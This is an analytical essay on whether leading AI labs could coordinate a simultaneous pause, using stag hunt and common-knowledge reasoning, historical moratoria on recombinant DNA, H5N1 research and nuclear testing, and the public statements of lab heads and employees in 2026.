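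Anthropic also promised not to use any new frontier model for AI capabilities research for 14 days after training it. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers this hopelessly inadequate. He compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. If he is right, the recent record is mainly evidence that labs can tolerate pauses that achieve little.

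### When a short lead grows

Timing would matter more if AI did much of the work of AI research, because a lab that kept working while its rival was paused would gain better research tools as well as extra time. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to help build the next generation of AI.

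Suppose two labs start out equal, and the capability of each lab's AI, on some suitable scale, doubles at regular intervals while the lab is working. The table shows how far ahead one lab gets while the other is paused, using illustrative doubling times.

| Time for capability to double | Lead after 9 hours | Lead after 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 0.1% | 4% |
| 7 days | 4% | 2.7 times as capable |
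| 1 day | 30% | About 1,000 times as capable |

Nobody would notice a late start of nine hours if the doubling time were six months, but the same delay might decide who wins if the doubling time were one day.

The lead does not necessarily grow when measured in time, though. If each lab's speed depends only on how capable its own AI is, a lab that loses nine hours reaches every later milestone nine hours late, however fast progress becomes. The lead could grow to nine days only if being ahead also brought the leader something else, such as customers, staff or money for chips. Otherwise, the nine hours matter only if the leader can do something decisive in that time.

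Repeated delays add up, but a late start to a pause happens only once. In the AI Futures Project's model, a lab that applied Anthropic's 14-day wait to each new model throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

A defender of premise 1 could answer that labs will agree to pause only when the danger is obvious, and that progress may then be at its fastest. That is plausible, and it would make precise timing much more important. It is also a reason to pause earlier, while imprecise timing would still do little harm.

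Some losses may come all at once, which is a more serious difficulty. A lab that stops first may lose engineers to a rival still working at the frontier, or customers who want the newest model, and they may not come back when it resumes. Restarting a large training run may be expensive too. These losses add a fixed amount to the formula above, and a lab cannot avoid them by ending its pause early. The larger they are, the more a pause resembles the attack in the coordinated attack problem.

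It is hard to say how large they are. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes the opposite effect on staff. He writes that many of Anthropic's recruits chose it because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in saying this, and he admits that the effect is stronger for a leading company, so a lab that fell behind would lose some of its influence.

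A pause can also leave much of the business running. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes a temporary pause in which labs must use all their computing power to run existing models for outside customers. They would keep earning money. One weakness is that labs might generate and stockpile training data before the pause. A lab that stockpiled for a week and paused on time could gain more than one that paused nine hours late.

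### Stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma

All of this assumes that each lab wants to pause if the others do. That holds in the pausing game because a lab that continues while its rival is paused gains nothing. Suppose instead that it gains *t*. If *t* is less than *b*, the game is still a stag hunt, and each lab needs only assurance that the other will stop. If *t* is greater than *b*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and that assurance won't lead either lab to pause without enforcement.

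A lab can gain from a paused rival only until the rival notices and resumes work, so *t* also depends on time. Suppose each lab values a joint pause as much as a 20-day lead. If a lab could race in secret for 30 days, it would gain more by cheating than by pausing, and the labs would be in a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival would resume work after ten days, it would gain more by pausing, and the labs would be in a stag hunt. A fixed end date weakens this deterrent, because the rival could not respond to cheating that began in the last ten days until the pause was over. A pause that lasts until some condition is met has no final stretch known in advance.

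In July 2026 Axios called the labs' position a "classic prisoner's dilemma", arguing that AI may be safer if everyone slows down together but that any lab or country that slows down alone risks defeat. That description fits a stag hunt equally well. The two games differ in whether a lab would slow down if it knew the others were doing so, which the description leaves out. The July open letter on pacing, by then signed by more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, leaves it out too. They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any lab from slowing down unilaterally. That explains why a lab doesn't go first, but it doesn't show whether the lab would slow down if it knew the others were.

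The lab heads' statements suggest that labs face a stag hunt, but a lab in a prisoner's dilemma would also want its rivals to slow down, and would have good reason to say the same things. Sam Altman of OpenAI told reporters in July that pacing was in everyone's interest, and in September he wrote that it would be "well worth this cost", as ABC News reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

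Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, by contrast, has pushed back against a coordinated slowdown. If he would race even if everyone else stopped, and would also prefer a race to a joint pause, then neither game describes Meta's position. Assurance that the others would pause wouldn't change his choice, and enforcement would leave him worse off in his own view. The other labs would then have to decide whether a pause without Meta was worthwhile.

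#### Sacks's challenge

Late on 12 September, David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, that would show that their call was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season stunt (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). He argued that they were the frontier, so the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026) reports that Sacks also told them to stop asking for an exemption from antitrust law.

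Sacks is right that a lab can do a lot alone, as the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic show. But whether a lab pauses alone is a poor test of its sincerity. In a stag hunt, a sincere lab would keep going if it doubted that the others would stop. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would also keep going, while asking for a law that bound everyone. A lab would pass the test only if it found pausing alone worthwhile, in which case it would have no coordination problem.

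Amodei wrote in his September essay that common limits on the speed of progress would need coordination across the industry, and that some forms of coordination would need government support. Anthropic could give outside evaluators employee-like access on its own, and it committed to that at once. This difference is at least consistent with a stag hunt. Outside evaluators would also make cheating harder to hide, which lowers *t*.

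#### Grace's question

In April 2026, five months before the lab heads' statements, Grace wrote that she doubted a joint pause was as hard to arrange as people suppose. She doubts it would fail to happen if Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also builds frontier AI, talked and decided that they all wanted to pause. She suggests that they could win over the other people they needed, or work out how to verify and enforce the deal. She points out that the four are rich, powerful and clever, and that one of them is a world team champion at the board game Diplomacy. She also asks whether any of them could get China's leader on the phone.

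In her questions, Grace assumes that the situation is a stag hunt, or close enough that a few determined people could make it one. Those who replied to her mostly dispute that.

One reply is that lab heads have less power than she supposes. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis answer to boards, investors or a parent company, who may take away their power if progress stops. Musk has more control over his company but still depends on investors who expect growth. All four could therefore want a pause, and believe the others are sincere, but lack the authority to commit their companies to one. A meeting of the four would not solve that problem.

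Another reply is that the labs may not want a pause enough. People overestimate their chances of winning, which is also a common explanation for wars. Two labs might each prefer a 49% chance of controlling everything, with a 2% chance of destroying the world, to a guaranteed half share. Or a lab might trust its own safety methods, distrust its rival's, and see a joint pause as letting a more dangerous developer catch up. In either case *t* would be large, and the labs would again face a prisoner's dilemma.

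The evidence doesn't show which game the labs are in, and different labs may well be in different ones. But the replies don't refute Grace's strongest point, which is that if the labs do want a joint pause, so few people have to agree that they could simply ask each other.

### The objection from China

The most common objection to a pause by American labs is that Chinese developers would not join it. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and must not squander their large advantage in computing power. Amodei wrote in September that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over authoritarian countries, or projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly for this reason.

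Taken at face value, Amodei's September argument implies that American labs could slow down and stay ahead as long as the slowdown uses up less time than their lead. If the lead is six months, for example, they could stop for three.

Parrack thinks American labs can lose more time than their lead suggests. He puts the American lead in research at only a few months, but estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast at the same level of capability. At that speed, a lab that lost 90 days would make them up in about 100. This depends on export controls still keeping advanced chips from China. Parrack is also defending a slower pace of research rather than a complete halt.

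Chinese labs might slow down as well, even if they didn't want to. They learn partly by training on the outputs of American models, and the AI Futures Project points out that an American slowdown would leave them with less capable models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how long it would last, and how a small advantage in the best models would lead to military domination. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, endorses Amodei's more recent answer that there are other ways to restrain China and that the American advantage is big enough to allow reasonable precautions.

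Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than any American lead, so a deal with China is probably necessary. He still concludes that the United States should pause AI research and development first, as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious. If China refused a deal and seemed determined to race, American labs would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. Unlike in the generals' problem, one side would move first to persuade the other.

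The objection bears on how long a pause can last and who has to take part, but has little to do with whether everyone starts at the same moment. If the American lead is a few months, Chinese labs could join several weeks late without overtaking anyone. Two evenly matched American labs can tolerate less delay, because the one that paused even slightly later would take the lead.

### How close together the labs have to stop

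Labs don't need to pause at exactly the same moment, at least while capabilities take months to double. But eventual coordination, in which each lab is certain only that the others will stop some day, is too weak, because a lab that paused first would lose ground every day until they did, with no limit on the total.

Labs need to start pausing within some window of each other, and the more a lab loses by waiting for its rival, the shorter that window must be. The lab that would lose nine times *b* by pausing alone for 90 days loses a tenth of *b* each day. It therefore keeps nine-tenths of *b*, the gain it hoped for, if its rival joins a day late, and gains nothing if its rival joins ten days late. This lab could accept a window of a day or two, while a lab that had only put off a training run could wait for weeks. If capabilities were doubling every day, the window might shrink to an hour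 or less.

The labs should still name a date. Without one, each may prefer to start last, and in Morris and Shin's example that preference is enough to keep anyone from starting.

Premise 1 is therefore too strong. A more realistic version is that each lab will pause only if it is confident enough that the others will stop within a few days of it and that none of them would rather keep going. ε-common knowledge or timestamped common knowledge can meet the first condition, and labs can gain either privately. No announcement can meet the second condition if the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma.

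## How earlier moratoria began

Rivals have stopped work together before. In 1974 and again in 2012, biologists used joint letters to begin suspending experiments that they thought might be dangerous. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons one after another, and went almost three years without a test, from November 1958 to September 1961. In autumn 1991, President George H. W. Bush and then President Mikhail Gorbachev each promised to withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons.

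| Halt | Who moved first | When the others followed | Public and dated? | Conditional on others? | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | 11 scientists in the US, 26 July 1974 | No known dates | Public, effective at once, no end date | No | Seven months, until a conference partly lifted it |
| Research on transmissible H5N1 flu | 39 researchers together, 20 January 2012 | No gap among those who signed | Public, effective at once, planned for 60 days | No | A year, until the researchers declared it over |
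| Nuclear tests | The US and Britain, 31 October 1958 | Three days later, after two more Soviet tests | Public, with ten weeks' notice | Yes | 34 months, until the Soviet Union resumed testing |
| Short-range nuclear weapons (a withdrawal) | Bush, 27 September 1991 | Gorbachev replied eight days later | Public, no common start date | No | No agreed end |

### Two joint letters

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources. By 1974, several groups were planning to put new kinds of it into bacteria, and nobody could be sure the results would be harmless. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) announced that its eleven signatories would put off two types of experiment, whether or not others did, and asked scientists throughout the world to join them. One type might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics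 or the ability to make toxins. The other linked DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The halt was to last until scientists understood the hazards better or had adequate ways to contain them.

Many of the signatories' rivals knew about the letter before it appeared. In *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025) report that one signatory outlined its recommendations at a workshop in Belgium in late May, where the audience generally agreed with them. Another did the same at a meeting in New York State about a week later. The news spread through the field in stages, over about two months. Scientists who joined the moratorium did not have to announce it, so there seems to be no record of when each laboratory stopped.

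Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the US National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The letter did not remove all suspicion. Charles Weissmann, a molecular biologist in Zürich, recalled someone telling him that the Americans were creating a "closed shop". This person thought the Americans had some very interesting early results and would probably carry on while the moratorium kept others from taking up the technique. Sacks was similarly suspicious of the lab heads in 2026. In both cases, the call for restraint was already public.

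In February 1975, participants at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety procedures and partly lifted the halt. Some restrictions lasted longer, and Grady (2012), in *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, dates the end of the moratorium to 1976.

Late in 2011, news emerged that two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between mammals. On 20 January 2012, the team leaders, Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, used a joint letter to announce a 60-day halt to this kind of work. The letter appeared in *Nature* and *Science* on the same day, as the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012) records. Of the four cases, this is the closest to the simultaneous public announcement in the argument about labs.

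But the researchers had to arrange the announcement first. *Pause on avian flu transmission research*, the version in *Science* by Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues (2012), has 39 authors, who presumably had to approve the text before it appeared. They wrote that "we have agreed on a voluntary pause of 60 days", according to the trade magazine Lab Manager. So ordinary private communication was enough for 39 people from competing laboratories to commit to the pause on the same day.

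A defender of the argument could reply that the signers had privately agreed only to sign a letter, and that the letter started the pause. That may be true, and a joint letter that appears only once everyone has signed does have an advantage, since nobody risks making a promise alone. But if private messages can bring about a joint public act, it is hard to see why they could not also bring about a joint pause.

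The researchers also had reasons to stop that didn't depend on what the others did. The US government had already asked both journals to withhold details of the two studies, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012). The teams had also already made their main discoveries, so a short pause set them back less than it would have a few months earlier.

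Sixty days proved too short, as one of the US government's biosecurity advisers had warned in CIDRAP News' *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*. The researchers, who had begun the pause together, extended it while governments reviewed their safety rules, and some governments finished before others. In October 2012, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that scientists whose own governments and institutions had approved the work should resume it. In January 2013, Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues declared the moratorium over in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, without waiting for the countries that had still not met its aims.

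### A nuclear halt that began badly

The nuclear powers needed two attempts to stop testing in 1958. On 31 March, the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. In his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev* (1958), President Dwight Eisenhower complained that the Soviets had just finished an exceptionally intense series of tests. He added that they reserved the right to start again if the United States went ahead with a series it had announced long before.

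The United States did go ahead, setting off more than thirty nuclear explosions between 28 April and 26 July, by the Soviet count. At the end of August, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, declared in an interview that Western testing had released his country from its promise. The diplomat Arkadev (1958) forwarded the interview to the United Nations in *Letter Dated 6 September 1958 from the Acting Permanent Representative*. Soviet tests resumed in late September.

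By the Soviet account, the Soviet Union stopped first, waited about five months for its rivals to follow, and then gave up. US intelligence was more skeptical. In a memorandum to the secretary of state, Cumming suggested that Moscow had used a normal gap between tests for political purposes, since it usually tested in August and the autumn. If so, the Soviets sacrificed little by halting, and the episode is weak evidence of how long they would have tolerated a real sacrifice.

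The announcement still put pressure on the United States. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III*, part of its official history, it left the country to choose between stopping its tests and looking warlike by continuing them. This is some evidence that publicity can help a pause by embarrassing those who don't join, an effect unrelated to common knowledge.

On 22 August, in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, Eisenhower (1958) proposed talks on suspending tests under international inspection, with the suspension renewable year by year. He said that American negotiators would be ready on 31 October and that the United States would stop testing for a year from the start of the talks, unless the Soviet Union resumed its tests. Britain made a similar offer.

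The date gave all three countries ten weeks to prepare, and each fitted in last-minute tests during September and October, as Burr and Montford (2003) note in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*. A lab that stockpiled training data before a pause would be doing much the same.

The Soviet government agreed to begin talks on 31 October but not to halt its tests then. In a statement that its ambassador Sobolev (1958) sent to the United Nations that day, in *Letter Dated 31 October 1958 from the Permanent Representative*, it called a one-year suspension "utterly unacceptable" and demanded a permanent ban. Because the United States and Britain had not joined the Soviet halt of 31 March, it claimed the right to match, one for one, every test they had carried out since then, until it got a permanent ban.

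Just before the halt began, the Soviets were privately more willing to accept a temporary one than their public statements suggested. On 27 October, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko told China's ambassador that Moscow would, if necessary, propose a five-year halt, provided it could first catch up in the number of tests. The Wilson Center's *Cable from the Chinese Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1958) adds that this offer would stay secret for the time being.

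The United States and Britain stopped on 31 October as promised. The Soviet Union tested again on 1 and 3 November, according to the Federation of American Scientists. For the two generals, this would have been the disaster they feared, with one side committed and the other not. But Eisenhower could wait. On 7 November, in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, Eisenhower (1958) said that the Soviet tests had freed the United States from its offer, but that it would continue its suspension "for the time being". He wanted to see whether Moscow would carry out many more tests or only a few, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*

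No more tests followed, so the moratorium on all three sides dates from 3 November, three days late. It began without a joint announcement, less than a week after the Soviet government publicly refused to take part.

Silence was useful evidence here, unlike in the generals' case, because the United States could detect most Soviet tests. It had announced the November tests within a week, so each later week without a detected test was evidence that the Soviets had stopped.

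The commitments behind the moratorium changed over time. On 28 August 1959, the Soviet government promised not to test again unless the West did, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Atom Tests*. Time magazine reported that Eisenhower extended the American halt by two months over objections from the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission. He then let it expire. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower (1959) declared the United States free to resume testing and promised only to announce any tests in advance. Neither side tested for another twenty months, even though France exploded its first nuclear weapon in February 1960.

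The moratorium ended on 1 September 1961, when Khrushchev, who had been under pressure from his military, resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin. President John F. Kennedy followed with underground tests in the middle of the month but held off testing in the atmosphere until the following spring. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, by Burr and Montford's count. Choosing when the moratorium ended probably gained the Soviets far more than their three extra days at the beginning.

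### Eight days in 1991

On 27 September 1991, Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its ships. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same but gave the orders without waiting for an answer. Gorbachev announced similar measures on 5 October. The promises never became a treaty and did not provide for inspections, and American officials later accused Russia of breaking some of its promises.

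Bush gave up little by going first. According to NTI, a nuclear security non-profit, a study by the US military's Joint Staff had recommended getting rid of nuclear artillery shells. They were expensive and unreliable, and more accurate conventional weapons had made them largely obsolete. Bush's national security adviser had wanted to remove nuclear cruise missiles from ships since the mid-1980s. A failed coup against Gorbachev in August also persuaded Bush that Soviet instability was a serious threat, which made a quick response more valuable than a carefully balanced treaty.

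In terms of the pausing game, *c*, the loss from acting alone, was close to zero for some of these weapons and may even have been negative. A government in that position needs little assurance from its rival. But the Pentagon's policy staff strongly opposed giving up the artillery, so at least some officials in Washington thought it would be a loss.

### Which lags the first to stop accepted

The two later nuclear cases show that a coordinated halt does not need a simultaneous announcement. Eisenhower accepted a three-day lag, during which the Soviets tested twice. Bush acted eight days before Gorbachev replied. Both lags were short compared with the time either side would have needed to gain a decisive advantage. The Soviets waited longer in 1958, but they then wanted compensation for the tests they had missed. These cases are consistent with the idea that the delay a party will tolerate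 depends on how much the delay would hurt it, as it would for labs.

The cases are much weaker evidence against the need for a *public* announcement. All four halts involved one, so they don't show whether rivals could start a pause by private agreement alone. A secret halt would also be much less likely to enter the historical record.

The cases also cannot show whether joint announcements work better than sequential ones. Both joint letters came from scientists, and both of the successful exchanges were between nuclear powers. The scientists belonged to a small international community and were postponing a few kinds of experiment, while the governments distrusted each other and were giving up tests or weapons. Any of these differences might explain why the scientists signed joint letters and the governments did not.

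Looking only at cases in which a halt began also leaves out the failures. In April 1985, the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests* reported that the Soviet Union was prepared to stop testing on 6 August. A retired American admiral found the wording "troublesome" because it left unclear whether the halt depended on the United States doing the same. The Soviets stopped testing that August for a year and a half, but the United States never joined them. This halt was public and had a date, and it failed more because Washington did not want to join than because it lacked information. Four cases are too few to show how common such failures are.

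### How labs differ from governments and biologists

Only three governments had to stop testing in 1958, and only two had to act in 1991. There are more leading AI labs than that, in more than one country. The number alone may not be a serious obstacle, since the biologists had many more laboratories to persuade. The nuclear moratorium also survived France's refusal to join, but France was far behind the other three, and a leading AI lab that stayed out would matter much more.

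A bigger difference is that work inside a data centre is easier to conceal than a large nuclear test in the atmosphere, which was very hard to hide. The Soviet government exaggerated when it said in 1958 that other countries detected every nuclear explosion, especially with regard to small underground tests. The biologists couldn't watch each other's laboratories, but a scientist who broke their moratorium would have gained little without publishing the results, which would have revealed the breach. An AI lab can use a discovery to improve its products and its own research without telling anyone.

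Commercial pressure was also much weaker. The biologists were mostly competing for discoveries and reputation rather than customers. Boyer, who signed the 1974 letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, when the restrictions were already giving way to official safety guidelines. If the letter had come a few years later, he would have had to consider investors as well as colleagues. The governments faced strong pressure from their militaries, but Eisenhower had the authority to overrule his officials, whereas the head of an AI lab who overruled investors might soon be removed.

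## What the labs' public statements of 2026 made common knowledge

In 2026 several lab heads publicly called for slower AI development, and more than a thousand AI company employees signed a letter about it. None of them named a date for rival labs to stop together, but the statements still gave each lab some information about the others.

### From Davos to the employees' letter

When Hassabis and Amodei spoke in favour of a joint pause at Davos in January, they were discussing a hypothetical case, so neither was offering to do anything.

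On 4 June, the Anthropic Institute, part of Amodei's company, published an essay on having an option to pause. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* describes the essay as a call for a verifiable way to pause. By mid-July, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had each published detailed views on regulating the most advanced AI, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found their recommendations remarkably similar.

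About two weeks later, Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) compared posts by a longer list of leaders and found that each leader named a different danger and a different remedy. Hassabis wanted an industry-funded body to test models before release. Amodei wanted mandatory safety tests and tighter controls on chips. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, argued for openly available models. A reader of every post would have known each leader's position, but not which measures they would all accept.

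The employees avoided this problem by signing a single text, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They made one request, which was that Washington back international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this was a request to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and OpenAI said in its endorsement that it believed the world might have to slow AI progress "at some point in the future".

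John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the letter because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He did not write that everyone now agreed to slow down, or even that a slowdown was necessary. He also wrote that he would like labs to start designing these mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

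He was probably right on that narrow point. Before the letter, a worried researcher at OpenAI could guess that people at Google DeepMind were worried too, but couldn't tell how many, or whether they knew about the worry at OpenAI. Afterwards, researchers at both labs could find each other's names on the same web page. Like the father in the muddy children puzzle, the letter's organisers told people something many of them already believed, but in a way that let them see who else had heard it.

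It's harder to say what the letter revealed about people who didn't sign. According to a count Mowshowitz quotes, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed, as did 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The rest may have disagreed, or nobody may have asked them to sign.

The signatories also meant different things by signing, even within one company. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that labs had to coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. His colleague Dean Ball did not know whether a deliberate slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought there should be a plan for one. Another OpenAI employee was "not in favor of stopping".

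Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, complained about the phrase "address emerging risks". He suspected that most readers would take it to mean problems like AI models hacking other companies, while the signatories meant machines replacing humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is ambiguous but defends it, because more explicit wording would have attracted fewer signatures. That trade is reasonable for a petition but worse for labs trying to predict each other's behaviour, because they learn less from a signature when the text is easier to sign.

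### Nine hours on 12 September

In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and three rivals endorsed it the same day. The table uses Berkowitz's times (US Eastern) and covers only what the four could learn from public posts. They may also have talked privately.

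| Time | What he posted | What he could know about the others | What he could not yet know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00, Amodei | An essay calling for slower progress in AI capabilities | What they had said before that day | Whether any of them would agree with the essay |
| About 11:00, Musk | "Dario is right" | Amodei's position | Whether Altman or Hassabis would agree |
| 12:30, Altman | He agreed about pacing and would also let in outside evaluators | Amodei's position, and Musk's if he had seen the post | Whether Hassabis would agree |
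| 19:00, Hassabis | The direction was right, but the details needed work | All three positions, if he had seen the posts | Whether the others had seen his reply |

Altman's reply was easier to predict than Musk's. Days earlier, OpenAI had published its support for working with other labs and for international rules on when development should "slow or stop", according to the Associated Press' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces Altman's post from the day of the replies, in which he also wrote that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks. Musk had signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause, but his AI company was conspicuously missing from the employees' letter in July.

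Each reply also acknowledged Amodei's essay, much as General B acknowledges A's proposal, but Musk, Altman and Hassabis did not acknowledge one another. If any post might have gone unseen and its author could not tell, the four would have been in the generals' position, and further replies would not have given them common knowledge.

In practice, each was almost certain to hear about the other posts within a day. Axios published an hour-by-hour account on Sunday morning, and the story was in the news around the world. Suppose that everyone was sure to see each post within 24 hours, and that this was itself common knowledge. The fact that all four had endorsed a slower pace then had the following status:

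- It was eventual common knowledge and ε-common knowledge as soon as Hassabis posted, with ε equal to one day.
- It was timestamped common knowledge for midnight at the end of Sunday.
- It was common knowledge by the end of Sunday if time is counted in days, but never if time is measured precisely and clocks differ slightly.

The first and last posts were nine hours apart, but if all four had posted at 19:00, they would have known exactly the same things by the end of Sunday. The limit on ε is the time a post takes to reach everyone, not the time the authors take to write their posts.

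The posts did not co-occur in Gonczarowski and Moses's sense, though, because nothing guaranteed that anyone would follow Amodei. At 10:00 he could hope, but not know, that the others would agree. He could still go first because calling for a slowdown alone sets a lab back much less than slowing down alone.

### What they agreed to

In his essay, Amodei described pacing as giving companies enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators enough time to confirm this. He wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

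Amodei proposed three steps. Labs would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

It is unclear how many of these steps Musk meant to endorse with his three words. Altman specifically promised to match Anthropic on evaluators, while Hassabis made no commitments for Google DeepMind.

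The statements also did not specify how much slower progress should be. In a passage on international limits quoted in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei wrote that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. Altman said that progress would remain rapid but should be "slower than it otherwise could be". A rival cannot check whether OpenAI meets that standard, because nobody can observe how fast it would otherwise have gone.

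Two weeks later, on 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that President Trump called "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Sundar Pichai of Google attended the White House meeting.

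The table compares the accord with the two earlier statements on five points that would matter for starting a pause.

| | Employees' letter, July | Posts of 12 September | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did everyone endorse the same content? | Yes, a single text | No | Yes, a single text |
| Was there a date for slowing down? | No | No | No |
| What would the labs do? | Nothing; the request was to the government | Let in outside evaluators, at Anthropic and OpenAI | Accept controls and audits, including outside evaluators |
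| Were the parties named? | Individual employees | No list of participating labs | Six companies |
| Were the others sure to hear of it? | Very probably | Very probably | Yes |

The accord came closer than anything else the labs did in 2026 to the father's announcement to his children. The companies' representatives gathered around one table and publicly committed to one text. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The labs were evidently able to make a joint public commitment at short notice, but this one did not commit them to slowing down.

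Amodei and Sacks interpreted even this text differently. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Sacks treated it, in Basu's words, as mission accomplished, and declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, so both could find some support for their view.

### Words and intentions

In his post of 12 September, Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei about pacing. By Sunday night it was common knowledge, by any reasonable standard, that he had written this. It was not common knowledge that he was sincere, that OpenAI would slow down, or how much slower he wanted to go.

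The obstacle to knowing Altman's intentions is different from the one the generals face. In Halpern and Moses's framework, Amodei knows that Altman is sincere only if Altman is sincere in every possible run in which Amodei would have seen the same things. But Altman could have published the same post insincerely, to head off tougher legislation. So Amodei doesn't know that Altman is sincere, and neither do Musk and Hassabis.

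The generals can reach many levels of knowledge about each other's knowledge, but they fail because they need infinitely many. The lab heads' knowledge of each other's intentions fails at the first level, *E*φ ("everyone knows φ"), where φ is "Altman is sincere". Posting simultaneously or more often would not have helped. They would have needed the kind of evidence that an insincere lab head was unlikely to produce.

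The public record is clearer about what the lab heads were not proposing. Both Amodei and Altman said that pacing did not mean stopping. In November Amodei rejected a pause outright, adding only that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.

That condition is about safety, whereas a lab in a stag hunt would promise to stop if its rivals did. Amodei did not promise that. His position is also hard to reconcile with his answer in January, when he said he would prefer a joint pause. He may have thought all along that the hypothetical could never come true, or he may have changed his mind. A rival hoping for a joint pause in December would have had good reason to think Anthropic would not offer one.

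Even if every rival had known that Hassabis was sincere, they would not have known what Google would do, because he does not run its parent company, Alphabet.

### Who stayed out

Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown, writing that every lab had the responsibility and incentive to move at whatever pace it needed to train its models safely. Yet Meta's chief scientist had signed the employees' letter in July, so even a very senior employee's signature was a poor guide to what a company would support.

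Huang also opposed the push to slow down. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" but objected to leaving it to a few labs and wanted other countries and academia involved, according to the Associated Press.

No Chinese lab joined in, and Berkowitz reported on 13 September that nobody in China was having a similar moment. When General A hears nothing from General B, he cannot tell whether his messenger arrived. The heads of China's leading labs could hardly have missed the news, so their silence is stronger evidence of unwillingness than B's would be, though they may have been waiting for their government to take a position.

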